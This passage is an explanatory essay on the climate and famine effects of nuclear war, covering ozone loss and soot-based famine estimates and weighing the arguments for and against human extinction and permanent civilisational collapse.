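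The amount of soot does not reliably predict ozone loss. In *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026) compared an India-Pakistan war releasing 5 Tg of soot with a US-Russia war releasing 16 Tg. The smaller war destroyed about 12% of the world's ozone, roughly as much as the larger one. Zhuo told *New Scientist* (Le Page 2026, *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*) that air rises more strongly in the tropics, so the smoke goes higher, stays longer and spreads more widely. The comparison does not extend to a 150 Tg war, which would release almost ten times as much soot as the larger war in the study.

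Ozone loss is less settled than cooling. Estimates for the same 5 Tg of soot range from Zhuo's 12% to about 40% in recent work that adds more chemistry. Burning cities would release chlorine and bromine, which can destroy ozone on the surface of smoke particles. Yook, Solomon and Stone (2026) report in *Wintertime Stratospheric Circulation Response to Smoke Injection from a Regional Nuclear Conflict* that 5 Tg of soot opens an ozone hole over the Arctic. The main danger to people is probably through food, because crops can't avoid the extra ultraviolet light as people can by covering up or staying indoors at midday.

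### How Xia and colleagues counted the hungry

The most widely quoted estimate of deaths comes from Lili Xia of Rutgers University and nine colleagues, who published it in *Nature Food* in 2022. They started from six amounts of soot and worked forward as follows:

1. A climate model gave the temperature, rain and sunlight at each place on the map for each amount of soot.
2. A crop model turned that weather into harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. The team assumed that all other crops would fall by the average of these four.
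3. A fishery model did the same for wild sea fish, which supply only about 0.5% of the world's calories. Livestock declined with their feed and pasture.
4. All international trade in food stopped, and people ate all stored food in the first year.
5. In the second year, each country gave as many people as possible the 1,911 calories a day needed to stay alive and work. Everyone else got nothing.

The team also varied what people did with their animals. In one version, people kept feeding livestock as before. In another, they ate half of the grain normally used as feed and gave the rest to the animals. The death figures below come from this latter version, which had the fewest deaths of any version without trade. The percentages compare the food available in the second year with that in 2010, when the countries in the study had 6.7 billion people.

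| Soot | Weapons on cities | Killed directly | Change in calories, livestock fed as before | Change in calories, half the feed eaten by people | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | −8% | +14% | 255 million (4%) |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | −24% | −6% | 926 million (14%) |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | −33% | −17% | 1.43 billion (21%) |
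| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | −42% | −28% | 2.08 billion (31%) |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | −49% | −37% | 2.51 billion (37%) |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | −81% | −77% | 5.34 billion (80%) |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is a war in which weapons hit the United States, Russia, China and several of their allies and neighbours. The team's statement that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan refers to the 37 and 47 Tg cases. The 47 Tg case involves 500 weapons, more than the two countries are thought to own. The 150 Tg case involves more than twice the 2,000 warheads in the National Academies committee's scenario for a large war.

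In the first row (5 Tg), half the animal feed goes to people, so the world has 14% more calories than in 2010, but 255 million people in countries that depend on imports have nothing to eat. By the same method, ending trade with no war and no soot would leave about 5% of people, or roughly 350 million, without food. All of the hunger in this row therefore comes from the assumption that trade ends, and eating the feed makes up for only part of the lost imports.

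That assumption has some basis, because governments do ban food exports when they fear shortages. In 2008, after fairly small rises in the price of rice, India and Vietnam restricted exports, several other countries followed, and people in the Philippines and parts of Africa faced severe shortages. Even the 5 Tg war would cut crop production by about 7% for five years, a bigger fall than any on record since 1961. But the estimate of 255 million deaths depends mostly on whether governments would stop exporting food.

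Sharing food would make the most difference in the middle rows. The team calculated that even after the 47 Tg war, the world would grow enough to keep everyone alive if people ate all the animal feed, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally worldwide. With that same amount of soot, the number of people without food could therefore range from zero to 2.5 billion, or higher if countries fed their animals as before.

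At 150 Tg, food production in the second year would come to roughly 650 calories per person per day, while an average body uses 1,145 at rest. If the world shared this food equally, everyone would slowly starve. The team's figure of 1.4 billion people fed assumes that some people get enough food and the rest get none.

### Why five billion deaths is not extinction

The 150 Tg case, the worst outcome in the modern literature on nuclear famine, leaves about 1.36 billion people with enough food at the end of the second year, more than were alive in 1850. News reports often present this case as close to the end of humanity.

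The count of 1.36 billion stops after two years, but crop production is lowest in the third and fourth years, at about 90% below normal. Many people who were fed in the second year would go hungry later, so the count is not a forecast of survivors. If only one in ten of them (an invented figure) lived through the rest of the decade, there would still be 136 million people, about 27,000 times the usual limit of 5,000.

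The method also could not show extinction unless food production fell to zero in every country, because it gives whatever food remains to as many people as it can support. Production does not fall that far in the model. Calories fall by about 99% in Russia, China and the United States, but by 67% in India, where people keep feeding livestock. Wheat harvests in Australia rise or fall only slightly. Xia and her colleagues set out to measure hunger, and their paper does not claim that humanity would die out or test whether it could.

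Existential risk researchers did not raise their estimates of the chance that nuclear war would cause extinction as studies of severe cooling returned to the scientific literature. When Robock and colleagues published in 2007, they knew of no other group that had modelled the climate effects of nuclear war in almost twenty years. Robock's *Climatic Consequences of Nuclear Conflict* now lists 44 publications by him and his collaborators since then, and most of the modelling studies among them report serious harm.

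Existential risk researchers are unlikely to have ranked nuclear war below extinction level because they didn't know about the new results. Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main funders, helped pay for both the 2019 climate study and the 2022 famine study. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce existential risks, has supported a $4 million research programme on nuclear winter. Some people in the field doubt that fires would produce 150 Tg of soot. But someone who accepts every number in the table can still think extinction very unlikely, because the disagreement with the 1983 researchers is now more about what would happen to the famine's survivors than about the temperature.

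### What could lower the toll

The simplest measures use food that already exists. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War estimated in 2013 that the world's grain stocks would last about 68 to 77 days. Xia's team assumed that no grain would last into the second year, but some would if governments rationed it strictly. Stocks that feed everyone for 70 days would feed a fifth of the population for almost a year, which is relevant to whether anyone survives.

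Diverting animal feed helps most after smaller wars. In the 16 Tg case, the food available to Americans falls by 46% if they keep feeding their livestock, and by less than 1% if people eat half of the feed. In the 150 Tg case, it falls by about 99% either way, since there is hardly any feed crop left to divert. Ending household waste helps a little more in the 150 Tg case, lowering the number of people without food from 5.34 to 5.08 billion.

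Farmers could also plant different crops or plant in different places. The famine study assumed that farmland would stay where it is now and that farmers would not switch to hardier varieties, though many would try. Yuning Shi and colleagues tested this for maize in 2025. According to Firstpost, they ran a crop model over ten years for six amounts of soot, from 5 Tg to about 165 Tg, and included the extra ultraviolet light that ozone loss would let through. In the worst case, the cold and dark cut the world's maize harvest by about 80%, and damage from ultraviolet light brought the loss to 87%.

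Shi's team found that switching to maize varieties that ripen quickly in cool weather could raise production by about 10% compared with making no change, which would still leave most of the loss. Farmers could not breed and multiply the seed during a famine, so the team proposed storing kits of suitable seed in advance for each region.

A more ambitious idea is to make food with little sunlight. The engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce made the case for this in *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), and Denkenberger later co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters to develop it. Some of these "resilient foods" use energy that plants stored before the war, such as mushrooms grown on dead wood. Others use energy from outside farming, such as edible protein made by bacteria that live on natural gas or hydrogen. Seaweed needs light, but much less than wheat does. Throup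 and colleagues (2022) studied how to convert paper mills, biorefineries and breweries to make sugar from wood and other plant fibre.

Resilient foods would be hard to produce at the scale needed. Giving 5.34 billion people 1,911 calories a day for a year would take about 930 million tonnes of sugar, or a similar weight of starch, and the world now produces roughly 180 million tonnes of sugar a year. Resilient foods would not have to replace the whole harvest, and output of a mixture could grow faster than that of any single food. But nobody has produced most of them near that scale, let alone in the year or so before stored food ran out. Xia and her colleagues left them out of their estimates. They thought these foods could save lives if the production systems were already operating, but that making all the changes in time for the second year would be hard.

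Estimates of five billion deaths assume that the world adapts very little. That is a reasonable starting point for a calculation, but it is probably too pessimistic, since people would have a year's warning that they will starve.

### What could raise the toll

The same study is also optimistic in assuming that farmers still have the fuel, fertiliser, machinery and roads they had before the war. SCOPE estimated that losing such supplies could cut the harvest by up to half even without cooling. In Xia's model, the 47 Tg war cuts crop production by up to half. If the two losses multiply, only a quarter of the normal harvest could be left.

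The crop model also leaves out ultraviolet damage, radioactive contamination, the loss of pollinating insects and the sudden frosts that can kill a crop in one night. It assumes there is always enough water for irrigation, although rainfall would drop. Xia's team compared its model with six others for the 5 Tg war and found that it gave smaller losses than their average. Most crop models were built for present or warmer climates, so their estimates of how crops would respond to sudden, severe cold are partly guesses.

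The study, like the Harwells' work in the 1980s, also treats the division of food within each country as perfectly efficient. It assumes that people who later die eat nothing in the second year, and that no food rots or burns in riots. In a real famine, people who would starve would first eat food that could have kept others alive. Armed groups would take some food, and farmers might eat their seed.

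Refugees would add to the pressure on countries that still had harvests, and Xia and her colleagues expected many to head for Australia and New Zealand. But the study also counts everyone the war killed directly among the people who need food, which overstates deaths from hunger by at most 360 million.

It is hard to say whether the estimated death toll is, on balance, too high or too low. The National Academies committee called it a paradox that policy is most needed where uncertainty is greatest, in the steps that depend on human behaviour. Export bans, rationing and power line repairs could each change the number of deaths by hundreds of millions, and climate models can't predict them. Resilient foods also depend on people and infrastructure. A paper mill, for example, can turn wood into sugar only if it has electricity and chemicals, its workers turn up and someone delivers the wood.

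## Why most researchers expect some people to survive

In the worst case in the famine studies, more than a billion people still have food two years after the war. Whether a few thousand of them, or their children, would be alive decades later is a separate question. Carl Shulman (2012), in *Nuclear winter and human extinction*, pointed out that almost nobody had tried to answer it. Philosophers had long discussed Derek Parfit's claim that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, but they had written almost nothing about how likely a war was to kill the last 1%.

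Shulman, an existential risk researcher, asked the climate modeller Luke Oman how likely it was that a war producing 150 Tg of soot would leave nobody alive. Oman, who had simulated such a war with Robock and Stenchikov in 2007, put the chance at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. If he was right, even someone certain that such a war was coming could put the chance of extinction at 0.01% or less. This is probably the biggest reason that estimates of extinction risk from nuclear war are low.

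### The argument

A nuclear war would cause human extinction only if it killed everyone everywhere or left so few survivors that they later died out. Researchers who doubt this would happen rely on the following premises.

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| Most bombs would fall in the Northern Hemisphere | Geography, since all nine nuclear-armed states are there, though their target lists are secret |
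| Fallout would leave large areas safe | Physics, and measurements from weapons tests |
| Some places could still grow food or catch fish | Climate, crop and fishery models, which mostly assume working farms and boats |
| Stored food could carry a small remnant through the worst years | Estimates of existing stocks, plus a guess about who would get them |
| Survivors could live without industry and without destroying one another | History, plus guesses about behaviour |
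| A few thousand people would be enough to continue | Genetics, and studies of small animal populations |
| Groups in different places would not all fail for the same reason | Mostly a guess |

The argument is strong because humanity would survive if people survived in just one place. But several of these premises have to hold in that place at the same time. An island with good harvests could still fail if its people fought over the food.

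### Oman's estimate and the Toba eruption

Oman started from the closest comparison he knew, the eruption of the Toba supervolcano in Indonesia about 70,000 years ago. Some evidence suggests that the human population shrank severely around that time. Shulman reasoned, and Oman agreed, that many eruptions of this size must have happened over tens of millions of years without wiping out the ancestors of humans, so the chance of extinction from any one must be low. Oman expected survivors of a nuclear winter to live mainly by fishing and by farming with little or no fertiliser or fuel.

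His estimate depended mostly on the Southern Hemisphere, because the species would continue even if everyone in the north died. He thought there was a 20–30% chance that the northern climate would be materially worse than after Toba, but only about a 1–5% chance of this in the south.

Together, these numbers imply an estimate that Oman did not state. If the chance of extinction is at most 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a southern climate worse than Toba's is at least 1 in 100, then the chance of extinction in that worse climate is at most 1%. This figure rests on Oman's judgment alone, because the comparison with Toba can't support an estimate about harsher conditions.

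The comparison has other problems. Oman said that later papers had found a smaller climate effect from Toba than he had assumed. If a milder shock nearly wiped people out, a nuclear winter would be considerably more dangerous than he thought. But *No Place to Hide?* reports that India and sub-Saharan Africa did reasonably well as refuges after Toba. That suggests people can cope with such a shock, but it may also mean the eruption was too mild for us to learn much from it. Humans would also find a record of survival even if they had only been lucky, because a species that died out could not study its past.

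Oman said that he had never made such an estimate before, that he could be wrong, and that he did not know of anyone else who had published one. Two colleagues he consulted replied in general terms, "very close to 0" and "very low probability". He also said he had no good feel for how much harder it is to kill 100% of people than 99%.

### Blast and fallout

Later writers relied on Oman's answer. Jeffrey Ladish quoted it as plausible in *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* (2020), where he estimated a below 1% chance that a full-scale war with existing weapons would cause human extinction. He considered blast, radiation and climate effects separately, and thought only climate effects were even remotely plausible as a cause of extinction.

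Ladish's fallout calculation was deliberately pessimistic. He imagined 14,000 warheads of one megaton each, all exploding at ground level, where they produce the most fallout. Each would cover about 8,000 square kilometres with radiation strong enough to kill most people without shelter, for a total of 112 million square kilometres. He compared this with the Earth's whole surface of 510 million square kilometres, which includes the sea. Land covers only about 149 million, so the attack he imagined would reach three-quarters of it.

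His conclusion still holds despite the mistake because no such arsenal exists. Today's usable warheads have a combined yield of at most about 2,000 megatons. If the area covered by fallout grows in proportion to yield, they could contaminate some 16 million square kilometres, or about a tenth of the world's land. Military planners would also explode many of them in the air, which produces little fallout nearby, and would have no reason to spread them evenly across the world. The most dangerous radiation fades within weeks, so even simple shelters would save many people. The argument about fallout is the best-supported part of the case for survival.

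James Scouras of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory made the strongest claim. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019), he wrote that there is "no credible scenario" in which humans fail to survive and repopulate the Earth. He supported this mainly with the history of earlier fears. In 1942, physicists on the American bomb project considered whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and calculated that this was virtually impossible. People then feared fallout, as in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), in which Melbourne's residents wait for the radiation to reach them. Later they feared ozone loss, and then nuclear winter.

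That history gives some reason to doubt the next extinction scare. But experts also missed large effects for decades, since nobody worked out the danger from smoke until 1982. Ladish takes this as a reminder that other effects may remain undiscovered. Scouras is certain that some people would survive, which is hard to reconcile with his view that the consequences of nuclear war are highly uncertain. He also does not work out who the survivors would be or what they would eat.

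### Where food would still grow

In a 2022 study of island refuges, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson estimated which island nations could still feed their people after a nuclear war. They took the calories each nation produces per person, reduced them by the crop losses that Xia and her colleagues had calculated, and checked which nations could still supply 2,200 calories per person per day. In the 150 Tg soot case, five of 38 could.

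| Island nation | Calories per person per day before the war | After 150 Tg of soot | Extra people it could feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | 231,000 |

These figures come from the preprint. The journal version revised some numbers but named the same five islands. Together, the islands could feed almost 90 million people on top of their own populations. The result relies on the famine study's crop model and its assumption that farms still get their supplies, so it is not independent evidence for that study.

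Toby Ord found it hard to see why New Zealand would not come through a nuclear war with most of its technology and institutions intact. Boyd and Wilson doubted that it would. New Zealand imports all its refined fuel and has closed its only oil refinery. Its food travels almost entirely by road, and in 2022 only 1.2% of its vehicles were electric. It also makes few of the spare parts its machines need. If trade stopped, they thought, the country might fall back to farming at an 18th-century level.

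A rough calculation shows how much this matters for extinction. If the loss of supplies cut harvests by half, which was SCOPE's upper estimate, New Zealand would have 2,000 calories per person, enough to feed about nine-tenths of its people at the 2,200 level. Australia would still have more than twice what it needs. Such losses could cause great suffering and end industrial life in New Zealand, but they would not come close to killing everyone there. (Whether a society in that condition could rebuild is a separate question.)

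Conditions would also vary within each country. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of New Zealand, cites cooling of up to 5 °C there and crop losses of 8 to 61%, depending on the war. A drop of 3 °C would delay the wheat harvest in Canterbury by about 40 days. Further south, in Southland, grain might not ripen at all.

Oman's plan to rely on fishing now looks weaker, because *No Place to Hide?* reports that models predict smaller catches in most seas. Catches also fell in many regions after Tambora erupted in 1815. But a small group of survivors would not need many fish. Today's catch supplies about 0.5% of the world's calories, which could feed 41 million people, and half of it could feed about 20 million. They would still need nets, boats and some way to power the boats.

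Australia is less safe than its harvests suggest. It is a US ally and hosts Pine Gap, an intelligence base that an enemy might attack. Refugees or an invading army might also try to reach the country. An attack on a few targets would leave most farmland undamaged, but it could cripple the ports and power grid that modern farms depend on.

### How long stored food would last

If harvests failed even in the best places, survivors would have to live on existing food. The world's grain stocks could feed everyone for about 70 days. The same grain could feed 1 percent of the present population, about 82 million people, for about 19 years.

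Some stocks would burn or become unreachable. Luisa Rodriguez (2020), who wrote one of the most detailed analyses of whether a collapse would lead directly to extinction, assumed that a nuclear war would destroy 55% of them, because about that share of people live in nuclear-armed states or their allies.

| Assumption | How long the grain lasts 82 million people |
|---|---|
| All the grain survives, and nobody else eats any | 7,000 days, or 19 years |
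| The war destroys 55%, and nobody else eats any | 3,150 days, or almost 9 years |
| The war destroys 55%, and everyone alive today eats normally from the rest for 30 days | 150 days, or 5 months |

A nine-year supply would cover the worst of a nuclear winter. But the first two rows depend on 82 million people taking control of the grain at once and keeping it from eight billion others. The last row leaves out deaths in the war and food in people's kitchens, but it shows how quickly the grain would run out if everyone ate from it.

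The grain would also have to be near the people who need it, since grain in Kansas can't feed people in Tasmania without ships. And it would have to stay edible. Rodriguez found that if only 800,000 people survived, they would have far more food than they could eat, so the limit would be how long the food keeps.

Her readers disagreed about who would end up with the food. Shulman, commenting on her post, added that the world has about a billion cattle, a billion sheep, 700 million pigs and 450 million goats. He thought these animals could provide hundreds of billions of daily rations. Every hundred billion would feed 82 million people for more than three years, if people could preserve the meat. He also noted that if transport broke down, people would eat their animals locally, and this unequal access to food would make it more likely that somebody survived.

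The engineer David Denkenberger was less sure that anyone could defend a store of food, since desperate attackers would have weapons too. He warned that if there were too little food and people shared it fairly equally, everyone would starve. Equal sharing would save the most lives after a smaller war, but in the worst famine it could be the most dangerous choice for the species.

Rodriguez expected violent competition for food, but thought the fighting would mostly stop once there was enough for the people who remained. One reader objected that people also fight for power and revenge, and that survivors would have much to avenge. Whether the fighting would stop is among the least studied parts of the argument. It matters less for a country such as Australia if its harvest continues.

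### How few people would be enough

A population can be so small that inbreeding and bad luck wipe it out. Rodriguez took 100 to 1,000 people as the minimum for recovery, while Oman used 1,000 to 5,000.

Biologists usually work with the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised, randomly breeding population that would lose genetic variety as fast as the real one. It is normally smaller than the number of individuals, because some have many offspring and others none. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters, describes a common rule from 1980 that a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid harm from inbreeding in the short term, and at least 500 to keep the ability to adapt in the long term. Some biologists want to double both numbers.

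According to *Population Size in Evolutionary Biology Is More Than the Effective Size*, estimates of the minimum effective population size for long-term survival once ranged from 500 to 5,000, but have settled between 500 and 1,000. An effective size of 1,000 could easily require several thousand actual people, so the 5,000-person threshold that forecasters often use for extinction is reasonable, if perhaps a little cautious.

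Small populations do not necessarily die out. The otters of England and Wales have an effective size below 500, and they are spreading. Rodriguez gives the human example of Ashkenazi Jews, who number ten million today but descend from about 350 people who lived roughly 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers grew rapidly.

But those 350 people lived among large populations that farmed and traded. Their descendants are good evidence that 350 people can carry enough genetic variety, but not that 350 people could feed themselves alone after a catastrophe. One epidemic or failed harvest could wipe out a village that size long before inbreeding did much harm.

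### Whether separate groups would fail together

At the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Rodriguez first estimated that a US–Russia war would put about 30 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, with a likely range of 14 to 66 Tg. That is far below the 150 Tg in Oman's case. She later considered three hypothetical disasters, of any cause, that killed 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people, and asked whether humanity would die out within about a generation. She thought extinction was "exceedingly unlikely" in the mildest case, "very unlikely" with 90% dead and a nuclear winter, and "fairly unlikely" even if only 800,000 people remained.

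To test her conclusions, she supposed that survivors lived in separate groups. If each of *n* groups has the same chance *p* of dying out, independently of the others, the chance that they all die out is *pⁿ*. These are the results for her 800,000 survivors.

| Groups | Chance that each dies out | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 3,100 |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
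| 80 groups of 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 4,600 |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

Rodriguez thought 90% was the most pessimistic reasonable figure for groups of 10,000, and 80% for groups of 100,000. She guessed that extinction would become more likely than not at between 8,000 and 80,000 survivors. Nearly all of the billion or more people still fed in the worst famine case would have to die before the population fell that low.

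The weakness of this argument is that it assumes the groups' fates are independent. Suppose the 80 groups, each with a 90% chance of dying out, also face a one-in-ten chance of a shared hazard that would raise each group's chance of dying out to 99.9%. The average group's chance of dying out rises only from 90% to 91%, but the chance that every group dies out rises from 1 in 4,600 to about 1 in 11. Almost all the danger now comes from the shared hazard, and adding more groups helps much less.

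Survivors of a nuclear war would share several hazards. Soot in the stratosphere and damage to the ozone layer spread around the world. Every port would lose trade at once, and refugees could carry disease from one refuge to the next. An island is isolated but still depends on sunlight. In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) proposed refuges that do not depend on the Earth's surface at all, such as sealed underground shelters.

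Rodriguez acknowledged that her sums would understate the danger if groups failed together, but she expected distant groups to have mostly separate fates because their weather, skills and leaders would differ. A better answer to the objection is that a shared hazard would have to be deadly even in the mildest place on Earth to kill everyone, and nuclear winter would be very uneven. In simulations where the middle of North America cools by 20 °C or more, New Zealand cools by about 5 °C. The case for survival therefore depends mostly on how confident anyone can be about the best few places.

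That confidence rests on little research. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests that she may have spent more time on this question than anyone else. Yet she reports spending only two to three hours on whether people could still farm in a nuclear winter, and one to two hours on whether they would destroy each other. She called the study a first step. The other writers' work is not fully independent of hers or of one another's, since Ladish used Oman's estimate, Boyd and Wilson used Xia's crop losses, and Rodriguez consulted Denkenberger.

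### The case for extinction

Steven Starr, of Physicians for Social Responsibility, argues against this view in the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*. He expects daily frosts for one to three years in the main farming regions of North America and Eurasia, and no growing seasons for probably a decade or more. Most people and large animals would starve, in a mass extinction like the one that killed the dinosaurs. Starr asks whether the few people left could survive in a world full of radioactive and chemical waste from the ruined countries.

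The 150 Tg simulations do produce the frosts in the middle of the northern continents, but they don't produce a decade without harvests everywhere. By Starr's own figures, smoke would block 70% of sunlight in the north but 35% in the south, and in the famine study Australia's wheat harvest hardly changes. Contamination from nuclear waste would also be worst in the countries that fought. Rodriguez points out that Australia has a single nuclear reactor, and that the Chernobyl accident contaminated an area equal to about 2% of Australia, most of it not lethally.

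Starr's best point is that survivors would face cold, hunger, ultraviolet light, disease and contamination at the same time, without hospitals, and that researchers have mostly modelled these harms one by one. Sagan had the same worry in 1983. Starr accepts that extinction is debatable, but thinks the debate cannot be won and that people should not need an answer before they take the danger seriously.

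Brian Toon, who has studied nuclear winter since the TTAPS paper, came close to Starr's position in October 2026. The abstract of his talk at Stanford, CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), estimates that explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that environmental change and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many, "approaching the population of the planet". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter why study it now* (2026) reports that his book with Robock, *Earth in Flames* (2025), compares the extinction of the dinosaurs with the possible extinction of humans.

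The famine study estimated 360 million direct deaths in its largest war. Multiplying that by Toon's factor of ten gives 3.6 billion, less than half of humanity. The result reaches the whole population only if the explosions kill about 800 million people. Even then, a factor of ten is a rough guide to scale, too imprecise to distinguish a war that kills 99% of people from one that kills everyone. Toon also describes the asteroid impact as more extreme than a nuclear war, and the impact killed about 75% of known species.

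Toon and Robock know far more about soot and climate than most people who argue for survival. But the disagreement is largely about farming, fishing and how people behave, and neither side has much evidence on those subjects. Toon points out that there are thousands of papers on the death of the dinosaurs but only tens on what a nuclear war might do to humans, and that no US federal agency has set up the research programme the National Academies recommended in 2025. His abstract is a good reason to distrust a figure as precise as 1 in 100,000, but it doesn't explain how everyone in Tasmania would die.

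### Larger arsenals and purpose-built weapons

Nearly all of this reasoning concerns the weapons that exist now. Ladish agreed to make this explicit after readers questioned him. The world had more than 70,000 warheads at the peak of the Cold War, and it could build far more today.

In a comment on Ladish's post, Shulman estimated how many warheads the United States and China could build. The United States spent about a tenth of its national income on its military in the 1950s, compared with about a thirtieth in 2020. If both countries spent a tenth and put half of that into nuclear weapons, he calculated, each could produce more than 20,000 intercontinental missiles. With several warheads on every missile, they could have millions of warheads within a decade or so. Oman had told him in 2012 that a hundredfold increase in warheads would raise the chance of extinction, but by much less than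 a hundredfold, because there are only so many cities to burn. Oman thought the extent of the Southern Hemisphere's involvement in the war would matter more.

States could also build weapons with materials that stay radioactive for months or years instead of weeks, making land dangerous for longer. Ladish thought this would be hugely expensive and serve no military purpose, which may be why no state has built such weapons in large numbers. Russia has claimed to have a 100-megaton underwater weapon and has hinted that it could spread long-lasting radiation. Ladish put the chance of a general shift to such weapons over the next 70 years at roughly 3%.

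Shulman worries more about a war fought with several kinds of weapon. In his reply to Rodriguez, he wrote that most of the extinction risk lies in future conflicts that combine millions of nuclear weapons with many kinds of engineered disease and billions of drones that hunt down survivors, even in bunkers. Distance from the targets protects people from bombs, but it would give little protection from weapons designed to find and kill them, so groups on different continents could all die out for the same reason.

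Nothing like this exists yet, and the number of usable nuclear warheads has grown by only about 5% since 2017. A build-up to millions would take years, and other countries would probably notice. The case for survival is therefore strongest for a war in the next few years. Over the rest of the century, it also depends on what governments choose to build, which climate and crop models can't predict.

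## Whether a collapse could be permanent

Even if some people survive a nuclear war, their descendants might never rebuild an industrial society. Researchers know less about this than about soot or harvests. The most detailed study is an unfinished draft by Rodriguez, who published it with a warning that parts were probably "substantially wrong".

### Why the last 1% matters so much

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, though he expected most people to think the opposite. He argued that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and that civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so nearly all of its possible history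 is still to come.

The argument works only if the remaining 1% recover. If the chance that they do is *r*, and a permanent collapse is as bad as extinction, a war that kills 99% destroys, on average, a share 1 − *r* of humanity's future. Ten such wars do as much long-term damage as one extinction if *r* is 90%, but it takes a thousand if *r* is 99.9%. Someone who thinks such a war is a hundred times as likely as extinction should worry more about collapse if *r* is 90%, and more about extinction if *r* is 99.9%.

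The practice of counting a permanent collapse alongside extinction goes back to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Ord credits him with the term "existential risk" in the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*. Bostrom noted that a nuclear war could destroy civilisation even if people survived. He also thought that survivors might be unable to rebuild if the easiest coal, oil and minerals were gone, although records of today's technology could help them. Much of the later debate is about these two points.

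Parfit's conclusion also depends on counting people who never come to exist as a loss. Aird (2021), in *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*, argues that if life after a collapse would still be worth living, people who reject this view may see little reason to prevent the collapse beyond avoiding the deaths that come with it.

### The case that survivors would rebuild

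Societies have recovered from terrible disasters. The Black Death killed between 23% and 60% of Europeans, and European civilisation continued. Hiroshima regained its pre-war population within about ten years. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill used such cases to argue that even very severe catastrophes would probably not derail civilisation permanently.

The plague and the bombing of Hiroshima were both very different from a nuclear war that ends industry. The plague left tools, buildings and animals intact, so survivors had more of them per person. The rest of Japan helped Hiroshima rebuild. A grimmer comparison is the Americas after 1492, where disease and conquest killed most of the population and outsiders took much of the land.

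Rodriguez therefore considered a worse case, in which survivors lose both industry and farming. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world within about 5,000 years of the climate stabilising some 11,700 years ago, which suggests people would develop it again wherever the climate allowed. The return of industry is harder to predict because industry arose only once. Ancient Rome and Song-dynasty China both had long periods of growth that later stalled, and historians disagree about whether they nearly industrialised or lacked something rare that Britain had. Rodriguez's best guess for the average time between farming and industry was 10,000 years, and her pessimistic guess was 90,000 years.

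She then guessed how much faster or slower a second attempt would be.

| What differs the second time | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but many leftover objects | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in surviving books | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth, thanks to basic medicine and hygiene | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
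| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery roughly 3 to 90 times as fast. Her best guess was therefore that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess was 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Most of this speed comes from institutions, norms and values, a factor she called very speculative and for which she had the least evidence. Without it, the other factors combined would make recovery about 0.5 to 9 times as fast as the first time, so it could take longer than it did then. The best guess becomes 1,100 to 18,000 years.

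There is better evidence that knowledge would survive. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and about 700,000 of them are in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. About 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of a war and have very dry regions, where books could last for centuries. Survivors could also copy existing machines and melt down scrap metal. The first precise metal screws took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, but a survivor could use one from an abandoned workshop to cut more.

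People have sometimes failed to preserve or recover a technology even when they had examples to copy. Builders lost the Roman method of making concrete and had nothing similar until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing. People on one of the Torres Islands in the Pacific forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and were stranded for generations. Rodriguez thinks books would make such losses less likely, but people learn much of medicine and engineering by working beside someone who already has the skills. A small population can lose those skills in a generation, because few pupils surpass their teachers.

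A nuclear war would probably leave survivors better off than she assumed. Almost 900 million people work in agriculture today, so even if only one in a hundred survived, about nine million farmers would remain, many of them used to working without machines. Australia could probably go on farming even in the worst famine case. If New Zealand fell back to farming at an 18th-century level, as Boyd and Wilson feared, it would still be close to the level from which Britain industrialised, and its people would know about germs and electricity.

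Rodriguez turned her recovery times into probabilities by treating recovery as a race against natural disasters that could end the species. Her figures fit a simple formula. If recovery takes *T* years on average and natural extinction takes *E* years, then

P(recovery comes first) = 1 / (1 + *T*/*E*)

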